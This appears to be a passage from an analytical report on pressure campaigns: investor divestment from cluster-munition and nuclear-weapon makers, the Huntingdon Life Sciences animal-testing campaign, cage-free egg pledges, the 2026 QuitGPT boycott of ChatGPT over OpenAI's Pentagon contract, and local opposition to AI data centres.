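The total fell by $34 billion, or 80%, in six years, largely because companies were dropped from the list rather than because investors sold their shares. DefenceTalk reported that most of the first drop came from Lockheed Martin, which left the list because it had stopped making the weapon, even as the number of investors rose slightly. In 2018 PAX removed Textron and Orbital ATK, so their investors could drop out of the count without selling any shares. According to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*, an earlier count had found nearly $25 billion invested in those two companies, more than the whole fall from 2017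 to 2018.

PAX's *Worldwide Investments in Cluster Munitions* (2018) attributes the exits partly to financial pressure. It also points out that only 7 of the 88 remaining investors were based in treaty states, and takes this as a sign that the treaty works. The treaty probably does discourage investors in those countries. But all seven producers left on the list were in China, South Korea, India and Brazil, which have not joined the treaty, and companies tend to raise money at home, which may also explain the low number.

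The number of institutions with a public policy against cluster munitions is a better measure of the norm. It rose from 88 in 2017 to 110 in 2018, including large banks such as HSBC and Mitsubishi UFJ. Only 48 of the 110 policies covered every kind of investment.

### The campaign against nuclear weapons makers

PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons tried the same approach with nuclear weapons. Since 2013 their campaign, Don't Bank on the Bomb, has published reports on the companies that make the weapons and their investors. Governments adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, and it took effect in 2021. More than 70 states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO.

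Fewer than 30 private companies maintain and develop nuclear weapons, according to Kemp and colleagues. The campaign therefore has a short list of targets, but it has done them little financial harm. Their main customers are governments that regard the weapons as essential to their survival and will pay whatever they cost. The companies also don't need export approvals of the kind that Textron struggled to get.

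The law on nuclear weapons is also less clear than the law on cluster munitions. The older Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, and many European funds exclude only companies that supply nuclear weapons to countries other than those five. A fund in London can point out that Britain's nuclear weapons are lawful under British law, whereas a fund in a country that has joined the cluster munitions treaty cannot make the same argument about cluster munitions.

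Textron was a target of both campaigns. When it gave up cluster munitions, Don't Bank on the Bomb urged it to stop making parts for nuclear weapons as well. Textron had the same shareholders and bankers for both products, so the lack of foreign buyers for cluster munitions is a better explanation than investors' actions for why it dropped them and kept the nuclear work.

### Ukraine, Lithuania and the return of weapons makers

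Russia has used cluster munitions in Ukraine since the first day of its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. Between July 2023 and October 2024, the United States announced seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine. American officials put the failure rate of the artillery shells' submunitions at under 2.35%, but it was 6–14% in older tests. A common type of shell holds 72 submunitions, so on average fewer than two would fail to explode at the official rate, and four to ten at the older rates.

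The treaty did little to obstruct these transfers. Some of the shells came from an American depot in Germany, a treaty member, and crossed German territory. More than 20 governments expressed concern.

In 2016 nearly half the House voted to stop cluster munitions going to Saudi Arabia. In July 2025 its armed services committee rejected a ban on all exports of the weapon by 42 votes to 15. A committee is not the whole House, but the difference is large. Much of it is probably due to the change in recipient from Saudi Arabia, which was bombing a poorer neighbour, to Ukraine, which was defending itself against an invader that already used the weapon.

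American purchases have resumed as well. Elbit Systems, which had bought Israel's last manufacturer of cluster munitions, said in 2020 that it had stopped producing them. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the Coalition's yearly report. Profundo had worried that Textron might resume production, but the American government found a foreign supplier instead.

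Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty, and the first to leave any treaty that bans a whole class of weapons. It decided to withdraw in July 2024 and left in March 2025. It had never owned cluster munitions and had led the first UN resolution in support of the ban. The government said that Russia was using the weapon widely, that no neighbour had followed Lithuania into the treaty and that it needed every means of defence. Six NATO countries border Russia, and Norway is now the only one that belongs to the cluster munitions treaty. In 2025 the other five gave notice that they would leave the treaty against landmines.

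These fears have not spread to most members. No other state has left the convention, and Vanuatu joined in September 2025. Support for the yearly UN resolution fell from 148 votes to 121 in 2024, but 38 delegations were absent that day. Support recovered to 138 votes in 2025.

Norway borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, so a border with Russia is not enough to make a country leave. Lithuania had other reasons to doubt the ban, since its nearest allies had never accepted it and military planners saw a use for the weapon against a much larger army. By staying in the treaty, a government in that position gives up a defence that its enemy keeps. Campaigners can answer that unexploded submunitions would lie in Lithuania's own fields, but this argument is less persuasive to people who expect an invasion.

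European funds changed their rules in the same period, mostly for ordinary weapons. The Swedish bank SEB barred its funds from buying arms makers' shares in 2021, then let some funds buy them again in April 2022. Allianz Global Investors, a large German fund manager, relaxed its exclusions for sustainable funds in 2025, including those on nuclear weapons that the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits. The European Commission proposed to replace "controversial weapons" in its rules for green investment indices with "prohibited weapons", meaning landmines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons. Funds easily reversed exclusions based on their own ethics but mostly kept those backed by a widely accepted ban.

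### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and the UN Secretary-General wanted a treaty by 2026. Under the proposal with the most support, governments would ban weapons that nobody can use lawfully, such as those whose effects a commander can't predict, and regulate the rest. In 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. But the convention's review conference in November 2026 did not open treaty negotiations, which JURIST attributed to Russian and American opposition.

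Campaigners could copy Norway and take the treaty to willing governments elsewhere. The cluster munitions case suggests that such a treaty would bind few of the leading military powers but could still discourage companies and investors in other countries. Kemp and colleagues name autonomous weapons as a possible next target for investor campaigns, and PAX has asked technology companies to promise not to contribute to them.

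No comparable legal line exists yet for autonomous weapons, and it would be harder to draw. A cluster shell can be identified by the submunitions it contains, but a software update that an inspector may never see can allow a drone that needed an operator's approval to attack without it. Many air defence systems already fire at incoming missiles automatically, and few governments want to give those up.

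Blacklisting the suppliers of autonomous weapons would be harder still. Some suppliers of cluster munitions made parts with no other use, such as Orbital ATK's rocket motor. The chips, cameras and AI models in an autonomous weapon mostly have civilian uses too. OpenAI, for example, has a contract with the Pentagon and also sells similar models to schools and offices. If funds excluded whole companies, as they do for cluster munitions, they would have to exclude many of the largest listed companies, which most pension funds own shares in.

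The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed narrower bans, one on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and another on those designed to target people. The second comes closest to the cluster munitions model, because a company's sales brochures and contracts may show what a weapon is meant to attack. It would still not settle how to treat the company that supplied the software. Norway's fund could act in 2005 without a treaty because it knew which companies made cluster bombs. A fund that wanted to exclude makers of autonomous weapons today would first have to decide for itself which weapons count as autonomous.

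## Huntingdon Life Sciences: pressure on a company's banks, insurers and suppliers

The campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals, did far more financial harm to the company than share sales did to cigarette makers or oil companies. Lenders, brokers, insurers' agents and an auditor stopped working with Huntingdon, and in January 2001 it came within days of bankruptcy. But some campaigners used threats and violence, and the British and American governments responded by protecting the company. Campaigners against hen cages also put pressure on their target's business partners, but they did so lawfully, and several American states changed their laws.

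### The company and its opponents

Regulators require animal tests before a company gives a new drug to people or sells a new pesticide, and many companies pay a contract laboratory such as Huntingdon to run them. In 1997 the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed undercover film of Huntingdon staff abusing beagles. Customers cancelled orders, and Huntingdon made heavy losses. In September 1998 investors rescued it with about £20 million, but it did not make a yearly profit again until 2002.

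In November 1999 activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), which aimed to close the company within three years. It pressed Huntingdon and its shareholders, banks, suppliers and customers. Many protests were lawful, but activists also threatened people, burned employees' cars at night and attacked two senior managers, according to the *Form 10-K* (2002), the annual report of Huntingdon's American parent company, Life Sciences Research. Many of the firms that stopped dealing with Huntingdon were frightened, so their decision is poor evidence that they disapproved of animal testing.

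### Who left and who replaced them

Shareholders were among the first to cut ties with Huntingdon. In March 2000 SHAC sent the company's 1,700 private investors in Britain letters threatening pickets, and hundreds sold their shares immediately, according to IR Impact's *That sinking feeling* (2001). Phillips & Drew, a large fund manager, sold its stake after bomb threats. The share price fell 87%, from 27.5p in early 2000 to about 3.5p in late 2001.

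Shareholders who sold under threat could still find buyers. The Pharma Letter's *US stakeholder pulls out of Huntingdon* reported that Oracle Partners, an American hedge fund, sold its 8% stake because activists had threatened its staff, and that private investors bought the shares. Huntingdon had much more trouble replacing service providers than shareholders.

| What Huntingdon needed | Who left | Who or what replaced them |
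|---|---|---|
| A £22 million loan | Royal Bank of Scotland | Stephens, an American investment firm |
| A bank account | Commercial banks | The Bank of England |
| A market for its shares | London brokers and market makers | A move to the American market |
| Insurance | Marsh, an insurance broker | The British government |
| An auditor | Deloitte | Hugh Scott, a little-known auditor |

The company nearly closed over the loan, which expired in August 2000. The banks extended it several times until 19 January 2001, when Royal Bank of Scotland refused to renew it. Stephens stepped in at the last minute. Progress Educational Trust reported that Royal Bank of Scotland wrote off £11 million of debt after the government intervened, and that Britain's financial regulator, unusually, let the new backers stay anonymous.

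Market makers are firms that continuously quote prices at which they will buy and sell a share. Without them, shareholders struggle to sell, and the company struggles to issue new shares. In London, Winterflood Securities stopped acting as a market maker for Huntingdon after activists threatened its directors and traders with violence at home. In October 2001 an American trading service dropped Huntingdon's shares because nobody had quoted a price for five trading days. The New York Stock Exchange had already suspended them in December 2000, when the company's total value fell below $50 million.

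Huntingdon left the London exchange in January 2002 and moved its legal home to the United States, where privacy rules gave its shareholders more protection. Its new parent company expected to join the New York Stock Exchange on 7 September 2005, but the exchange halted the listing 15 minutes before it was due. The exchange had reportedly received calls warning that activists might threaten it, according to BioSpace's *Huntingdon Life Sciences US Debut Halted*. The shares began trading on the exchange's electronic market 15 months after the halt.

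### Why banks left and customers stayed

Huntingdon's sales grew throughout the campaign. Revenue rose every year from $94 million in 1999 to $132 million in 2003 (Life Sciences Research, *Form 10-K*, 2004), and had reached $242 million by 2008. The 1997 film had driven customers away, but the much larger and more frightening campaign that followed did not drive them away.

The difference was probably how much each partner stood to lose by leaving. If a large bank earned a 2% margin on a £22 million loan, it would make £440,000 a year, which it would hardly notice and could easily spend on guarding its staff. A Huntingdon spokesman told IR Impact that City firms had little financial incentive to stay once the threats became personal. The firms would have thought harder about dropping one of their largest clients.

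A drug company that left Huntingdon risked delaying a drug, because some studies last up to three years. It could move new studies to a rival laboratory, but most drug companies also tested on animals themselves, and if they gave in over Huntingdon, activists could target their own laboratories next.

Secondary pressure therefore does most damage when the partner has little at stake and the target has few substitutes. Some inexpensive services are among the hardest to do without because the law requires them. British employers must insure themselves against injuries to staff, and a company with shares traded in the United States must file audited accounts. Deloitte's fee was probably tiny beside its total income, but its departure nearly caused a breach of the American rules. Accountancy Age's *Huntingdon parent escapes penalties* reports that the American audit regulator approved the replacement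 auditor just in time for Huntingdon's parent to file its report. American coal mines were vulnerable to the loss of insurers for the same reason.

Replacement financing can be expensive. In 2005 Huntingdon's parent, Life Sciences Research, sold its three laboratories for $40 million to a company controlled by its own chairman, Andrew Baker, rented them back, and used the money to help repay its main loan. Its net interest costs rose from $6.5 million in 2004 to $17.5 million in 2006, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2008, although it had about the same long-term debt at the end of both years. Some of the increase was probably due to the danger of doing business with the company. But the company also owed more than it owned, which would have worried any lender.

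Investors who ignored the campaign did well for a while. The parent company's shares sold for $2 in April 2002 and reached $39 in the summer of 2008, before falling sharply in the financial crisis. Baker later bought the company and took it off the stock market. The laboratories were still open when SHAC closed in 2014.

### Government as banker and insurer

The British government was slow to help at first, and Huntingdon's managing director, Brian Cass, criticised it for this in early 2001. It then gave the local police an extra £1 million for the cost of the protests and arranged the Bank of England account. In December 2002 the trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, told Parliament that her department would also supply insurance from its own resources. She said commercial damage to firms like Huntingdon would have "a very serious impact on UK scientific and medical research" (Hansard, 2002).

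Liability Risk and Insurance's *Huntingdon bail-out* reported that the government had never before insured a commercial firm, except against terrorism. Hansard (2003) records that Huntingdon repaid the full cost of the policy, so it cost the state very little, though taxpayers bore the risk of a large claim.

State support made the campaign less likely to succeed. SHAC could make one bank after another drop Huntingdon, but protests were unlikely to make the Bank of England, which had replaced them, close an account that ministers had arranged.

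### New offences in Britain

Parliament went further in 2005 with the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act. Section 145 makes it an offence to commit a crime or certain civil wrongs with the intention of harming an animal research organisation, if the act is likely to make someone break off or refuse a contract. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

A campaigner can legally write to a bank and politely ask it to close a laboratory's account, even if the bank agrees. If the campaigner occupies the bank's lobby and causes it a loss, the trespass would ordinarily be only a civil wrong, for which the bank could sue, but it can become a serious crime under the UK Parliament's *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005*. The Act exempts acts that are wrongful only because they persuade someone to break a contract. It also exempts trade disputes, so the offence does not cover strikes.

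The lawyer Benjamin Newton, in *Off balance*, argued that the offence was disproportionate because it turned minor wrongs into grave crimes when the target was an animal laboratory. In 2004 the government had said it might create a wider offence of causing economic damage to suppliers of animal researchers, according to the Home Office's explanatory notes, *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005* (2005). Such a law might have made even a peaceful boycott illegal. Animal Aid (2005), a British campaign group, reported that the House of Lords amended the bill after it and other groups sent peers briefings, and that the change reduced the danger to peaceful protest.

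In 2003 Parliament also reduced the minimum size of a public assembly from 20 people to 2, which let the police impose conditions on much smaller protests. The Home Office listed this among its measures against animal rights extremists, but it applies to all protesters, including those with no connection to Huntingdon.

### The American law and the convictions

The US Congress began to act seven weeks after the New York listing failed. At a Senate committee hearing on SHAC in October 2005, the chairman, James Inhofe, accused the group of relying on "crimes of violence and a campaign of fear" (*Opening Statement by Chairman Inhofe*, 2005). Two days later he announced a bill to strengthen the existing law. President George W. Bush signed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in November 2006, and the parent company's shares joined the exchange's electronic market less than four weeks later.

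A 1992 law already protected laboratories, and the new one also covers threats and damage aimed at people and firms that do business with them. It exempts lawful economic disruption, including lawful boycotts. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent and the House by a voice vote, which suggests that few politicians saw any advantage in opposing it.

In March 2006, before the 2006 law passed, a New Jersey jury convicted six of SHAC's American organisers under the 1992 law and other statutes. A judge sentenced them to between one and six years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2009. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. appeals court upholds convictions of animal-rights activists charged under terrorism statute* (2009) quoted a defence lawyer who complained that the government was prosecuting outspoken leaders for crimes they had neither committed nor planned.

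In Britain, police arrested 32 people in May 2007. In January 2009 a court sent seven organisers and supporters to prison for between four and eleven years for conspiracy to blackmail. Life Sciences Research reported that extremist activity then fell dramatically in Britain.

### Why the damage produced protection

The government had more reason to help Huntingdon as the company came closer to collapse. Ministers saw drug development as valuable to the country, and their own rules required the tests Huntingdon carried out. If intimidation closed Huntingdon, other lawful businesses would also have reason to fear the same tactics. Andrew Hawkins, who led Britain's Investor Relations Society, warned in IR Impact that activists could attack the drug company GlaxoSmithKline next, and then supermarkets for selling meat.

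The campaign also made the company easier to defend. In 1997 the public had seen Huntingdon's staff mistreating dogs, but by 2001 the news included burned cars and an attack on Cass outside his home. The Queen honoured him the following year, and in 2006 the prime minister, Tony Blair, signed a petition supporting animal research. Huntingdon's parent company said the press had become increasingly favourable. Its opponents agreed, and Animal Aid's *Huntingdon's 11th hour reprieve* called the coverage "hysterically pro-Huntingdon". This evidence covers newspapers and politicians, and the wider public may have been less friendly. Pink Sheet's *Rescuing Huntingdon* described much of the British public as sceptical about scientific research.

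SHAC made association with Huntingdon dangerous, which is different from making it disreputable. The Labour Party, then in government, sold its Huntingdon shares under pressure from the campaign, but its ministers went on to supply the company with banking and insurance. They would have found that much harder to defend if they had seen the company as a disgrace.

The backlash had causes besides violence. Coal companies won protective laws in several American states after banks lawfully stopped lending to them. A government is likely to step in when it values the industry and expects voters to approve, or at least not to mind. Voters are much more likely to approve when campaigners commit crimes. SHAC's demand also left no room for compromise, since Huntingdon could not satisfy it without closing.

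### Cage-free eggs

Campaigners for hen welfare also used secondary pressure. In the 2000s most American eggs came from hens in cages too small to spread their wings in. Groups such as the Humane Society of the United States and The Humane League pressed restaurants and supermarkets to stop buying these eggs by publishing undercover film, running advertisements and organising protests. They asked for a different kind of egg and did not ask for egg farms to close.

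Eggs are a small part of a restaurant chain's costs, while its brand may be worth billions. In September 2015 McDonald's, which used about two billion eggs a year in the United States, promised to buy only cage-free eggs there within ten years. Walmart and many others made similar promises in 2016. Farmers could not easily replace these customers, because a few large chains buy a great many eggs.

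Companies kept many of their promises. McDonald's finished the change in the United States in early 2024. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups, counted about nine in ten of the pledges due worldwide by 2022 as fulfilled. American supermarkets did much worse. Walmart warned that it would probably miss its 2025 target, and Kroger lowered its target and postponed it to 2030.

It is harder to tell whether the pledges led to new laws, because laws and pledges alternated:

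- 2008: California voters passed Proposition 2, which required more space for hens on the state's farms.
- 2010: California extended the rule to eggs from other states, starting in 2015.
- 2015–2016: McDonald's, Walmart and many other companies made their pledges.
- 2016: Massachusetts voters banned the sale of eggs from hens kept in cramped cages.
- 2018: California voters passed Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens from 2022.
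- 2019: Michigan, Oregon and Washington state passed cage-free laws.

The first Californian law, Proposition 2, came before most of the pledges, so they can't explain it. About 63% of voters supported it, and about the same share supported Proposition 12 ten years later. The pledges don't seem to have won over many more Californians, although Proposition 12 was stricter.

They probably had more influence on the egg industry. Producers who had already paid for cage-free barns did not want to compete with cheaper eggs from caged hens. In Michigan, egg producers supported the 2019 law. Companies' promises had turned some likely opponents of regulation into supporters.

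The pledges also seem to have changed farming beyond what the laws required. About 10% of American hens were cage-free in 2015. By early 2024, California, Massachusetts, Washington state, Oregon and Nevada had cage-free rules in force for eggs sold there, and about 18% of Americans lived in those states. If people in those states ate only cage-free eggs and other Americans still bought them at the 2015 rate, about 26% of hens would have been cage-free (18% plus a tenth of the other 82%). The actual figure was about 40%. The pledges are the most likely reason for most of the gap, though some farmers were also preparing for laws in Michigan and Colorado that took effect in 2025.

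Carpendale, comparing options for animal groups, also judged that the evidence for direct effects was better for campaigns like these than for divestment.

Lawful campaigning still met a backlash. Iowa and several other farming states passed laws against undercover filming on farms, and courts struck down some of them. Pork producers challenged California's Proposition 12 and lost in the Supreme Court in 2023. In July 2025 the US Justice Department sued California, arguing that the state's egg rules raised prices nationwide.

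## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT

In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to stop using OpenAI's ChatGPT, and it grew quickly when the company agreed to supply the US military. The campaign embarrassed OpenAI, which reopened its contract with the Pentagon within days. But the boycott cost the company little money, and the Pentagon kept its policy.

### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's contract

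A loose group of activists started QuitGPT in January, before the military dispute. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, they objected to donations by OpenAI's leaders and to its government contracts. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, one of the boycott's first prominent supporters, writes in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a group that raises money for President Donald Trump. He adds that the immigration agency ICE had used a ChatGPT-based tool to screen recruits.

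The military dispute began with Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor and maker of the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had held a $200 million contract to build prototypes for the Pentagon since July 2025, according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'*. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of the company's models. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand.

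The talks collapsed on Friday 27 February. Trump said he would order federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Within hours OpenAI agreed to run its models on the military's classified networks. On 5 March the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the designation, which the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Hegseth gave military contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's AI, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

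QuitGPT said that OpenAI had accepted military use for "any lawful purpose", including killer robots and mass surveillance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the contract included technical safeguards against abuse.

Anthropic and OpenAI were closer on military use of AI than the campaign suggested. The military already used Claude, most recently to analyse data for strikes on Iran. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control autonomous weapons, but he did not reject such weapons altogether. QuitGPT also recommended Google's chatbot, Gemini, although Google had its own Pentagon contract.

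### How many people left

QuitGPT reported 1.5 million participants at the start of March and 2.5 million a few days later. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that the larger figure covers people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media. The figure therefore doesn't show how many subscriptions ended. A later article, *Raving Against the Machine*, says that more than four million people had cancelled. That would be about one in twelve of ChatGPT's paying customers at the time, but OpenAI's sales show no sign of such a loss.

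Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks apps, has better evidence, because its estimates do not depend on what campaigners report. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives its estimate that American uninstalls rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, to almost four times Friday's number. Lee gives only percentages, so the actual number is unknown, and it may have been small compared with ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users worldwide. Deleting the app also does not end a paid subscription.

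One-star reviews of the app rose by 775% that Saturday, but people can leave an angry review and keep using the app. The number of Americans using it fell by 13% that day but was only 2% below the previous week's level, so the usual weekend dip probably explains much of the drop. Visits to the website fell more, by 17% compared with the previous week. Worldwide, daily use of the app rose by 3% on Monday.

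Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, calculated what a much larger boycott would cost OpenAI. If 10 million people left, four times the campaign's own count, and 5% of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month. Over a year, that is about 0.4% of the $30 billion it was aiming to earn in 2026.

Even if all 2.5 million participants were subscribers who cancelled, OpenAI would lose $50 million a month, or 2% of the target. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) values OpenAI's Pentagon contract at $200 million. To cost OpenAI that much in a year, the campaign would have needed about 830,000 cancelled subscriptions, equal to a third of the participants it counted. That is possible but unlikely, since only about one in eighteen ChatGPT users paid for it.

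### Whether the effect lasted

The wave of uninstalls faded over the spring. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) cites Sensor Tower estimates that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because ChatGPT had many more users than in 2025.

ChatGPT also lost market share to its rivals. Apptopia, another firm that tracks apps, estimates each app's share of the Americans who use a leading chatbot app on a given day. The figures below come from Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) and the two briefings before it.

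| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | about 4% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT's share fell by 3.3 points in February, when the Pentagon contract existed for only the last two days, and by the same amount in March, the first full month after the contract. Competition was already shrinking the share, which Apptopia put at 57% in August 2025. The decline almost stopped in April.

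ChatGPT's falling share also exaggerates its loss of users, because the whole market grew by 5% in March. Its daily American users fell by only about 3% (38.7/42 × 1.05 ≈ 0.97).

The dispute probably helped Claude. Its app rose from 124th in Apple's American store on 28 January to first a month later, and on 2 March it overtook ChatGPT in daily American downloads for the first time. But Apptopia found that 66% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58% in January. It also found that people who installed Claude on their phones spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. By August Claude's daily users were 12% below their June peak, though its share, at 14.4%, was still far above January's.

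OpenAI's annualized revenue doubled after the boycott began, from $25 billion at the end of February to about $50 billion by the autumn. Its third-quarter revenue passed $10 billion, about 50% more than in the second quarter, according to Webrazzi's *OpenAI'ın üç aylık geliri ilk kez 10 milyar doları aştı* (2026). ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion weekly users by December. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that paying subscribers rose from more than 50 million in February to more than 100 million in December, although only the December figure includes business plans.

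OpenAI missed its own targets. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was only about to do so in July 2026. But that deadline passed before QuitGPT existed. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that revenue later stopped growing for two months and that quarterly results were nearly 20% below the company's projections. The boycott peaked in March, so it is unlikely to have caused a slowdown in October.

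### What OpenAI changed and what the Pentagon kept

OpenAI quickly made some concessions. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* quotes Altman admitting that "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He said OpenAI would amend the contract to bar the military from using its systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens. By 5 March the company was reportedly negotiating further safeguards because its first attempt had not reassured the public.

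Lost sales can hardly explain such a quick concession, because OpenAI could not yet have known how many subscribers would leave for good. It could already see the headlines, the reviews and Claude at the top of the app store. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported damage to ChatGPT's reputation with consumers, and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praised Anthropic for standing up to the government. OpenAI may also have worried about its own staff. Amodei wrote in a leaked memo that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because it cared about "placating employees", and he dismissed most of its safeguards as "safety theater". But he was a competitor in the middle of a dispute, and he later apologised for the memo's tone.

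The Pentagon conceded much less. It had wanted a supplier that would not insist on Anthropic's terms, and it found one within hours. If the boycott had forced OpenAI to withdraw, campaigners would have had to stop Google and every other willing company from taking its place.

The action against Anthropic also continued, although public sympathy had brought the company customers. According to a November 2026 summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case,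 and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

QuitGPT's supporters did not agree on a policy to demand. About three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March. Some were worried about surveillance and autonomous weapons, others about electricity use, billionaires or human extinction. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the protest, hoped to build a "broad anti-AI coalition" from these groups. Such a coalition can bring more people to a protest, but officials cannot easily satisfy it with one rule change.

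### Research on earlier boycotts

Brayden King, who studies social movements at Northwestern University, examined boycotts of American companies that major newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005 to see which companies gave in. Press coverage was the best predictor of a concession, and companies were more vulnerable if their reputation was already declining. Heavily covered boycotts also lowered the target's share price. King thinks managers mostly react to bad publicity, because the typical boycott does little to sales.

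His newspaper sample leaves out unreported boycotts, most of which probably failed. Journalists may also write more about a boycott when the company already looks likely to give in, in which case the coverage partly results from the campaign's strength.

Mary-Hunter McDonnell, who studies how activists influence companies, worked with King on 221 boycotts from the same period, counting how often each company publicised its good deeds before and after the boycott. The companies did so more often afterwards, especially when the boycott had received a lot of press coverage. This is evidence that companies try to repair their image, but it doesn't establish whether they behave any better. OpenAI's new safeguards are hard to judge for the same reason, because the company had a strong reason to announce them whether or not they would restrain the military.

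McDonnell and Timothy Werner also studied how boycotts affect a company's standing with politicians, which is more relevant to government policy. After a boycott, politicians returned a larger share of the company's campaign donations, Congress invited it to testify less often, and it won fewer government contracts. The effects depended partly on how much coverage the boycott received.

These findings are good evidence that a consumer boycott can stigmatise a company in Washington, but there is little sign that this happened to OpenAI. In McDonnell and Werner's study, politicians had something to gain by avoiding an embarrassing company. In OpenAI's case, the government had wanted the contract that caused the embarrassment, and the Trump administration was already on bad terms with the company the boycotters preferred.

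### The dispute over tactics

Bregman argues that successful boycotts are narrow and easy. He thought ChatGPT was a good target because users could switch to an equally good chatbot in seconds, whereas people who left Facebook lost touch with friends and groups. He also thought OpenAI was fragile because it expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, had started showing advertisements and depended on investors who watched its subscriber numbers. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so campaigners could not ask the public to sell them, as they have with shares in the military software company Palantir.

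Bregman's main example is the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, where Black residents stayed off segregated buses for 381 days from December 1955. He says the boycott broke both the bus company's finances and segregated transport across the South. In April 1956 the company announced that it would stop enforcing segregation, but city officials obtained a court order to keep the rules in place. Segregation on the buses ended only after the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling against it that November. The boycott kept up the pressure and drew national attention, but economic damage to the company was not enough to change the city's policy.

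Some people who worry about AI doubted that leaving ChatGPT would hurt OpenAI. Most users pay nothing, and OpenAI pays for the computing behind each answer, so their departure could save it money. Bregman replies that free users' conversations still help OpenAI. Advertising has also made free users more valuable, and investors consider how many there are. The objection is strongest for heavy users of the free version and does not apply to paying subscribers.

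The boycott also sent customers to Anthropic, which builds models as powerful as OpenAI's. Alberto welcomed this because more competition makes it harder for one company to dominate. People who fear that competition is already pushing companies to build dangerous systems too quickly have less reason to welcome it.

Others propose a different kind of campaign, modelled on the one for cage-free eggs. Permanent staff would press one company at a time for a specific commitment, starting with private meetings and turning to protests and bad publicity if the company refused. Volunteers would help, but the campaign would not depend on sudden public anger. Microsoft might be a better target than a specialised AI company, because customers could turn against its whole range of products.

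An experienced animal-welfare campaigner saw a serious problem with this plan. A food company gives in when the campaign costs it more than the change would, and the cost of cage-free eggs is modest and easy to estimate. An AI company that slows down might lose a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so a campaign would have to threaten enormous losses to make it slow down. Campaigners also need precise demands, because a company that promises only to have outsiders audit its models can choose an easy audit. OpenAI's promise about surveillance fits this reasoning, since it was a specific concession that probably cost the company little.

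In September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a much broader boycott. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argues that AI companies admit their products are dangerous and have no serious plan to control them. Marcus doubted that AI would wipe out humanity but feared catastrophes such as engineered diseases and attacks on infrastructure. He had lost faith in Congress and the White House, and wanted companies to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people can't trust.

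Marcus asks for more than Bregman did, because people who boycott all generative AI have no equivalent product to switch to. In August, the month before his article, Apptopia found that Americans were downloading fewer chatbot apps than in the spring, but that average time per user across the leading apps, excluding Grok, was still rising. Apptopia suggested that some people who dislike AI keep using it for fear of falling behind. It also cited a CNBC report that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing would name public antipathy towards its product as a business risk.

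## Local opposition to AI data centres in the United States

The campaign against AI data centres has won more from American governments than any other campaign on AI. By October 2026 local governments had adopted more than 300 moratoriums, and on 3 November voters chose the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Most construction continued, however. Most opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and noise, and developers can often settle those complaints with money without making AI any safer.

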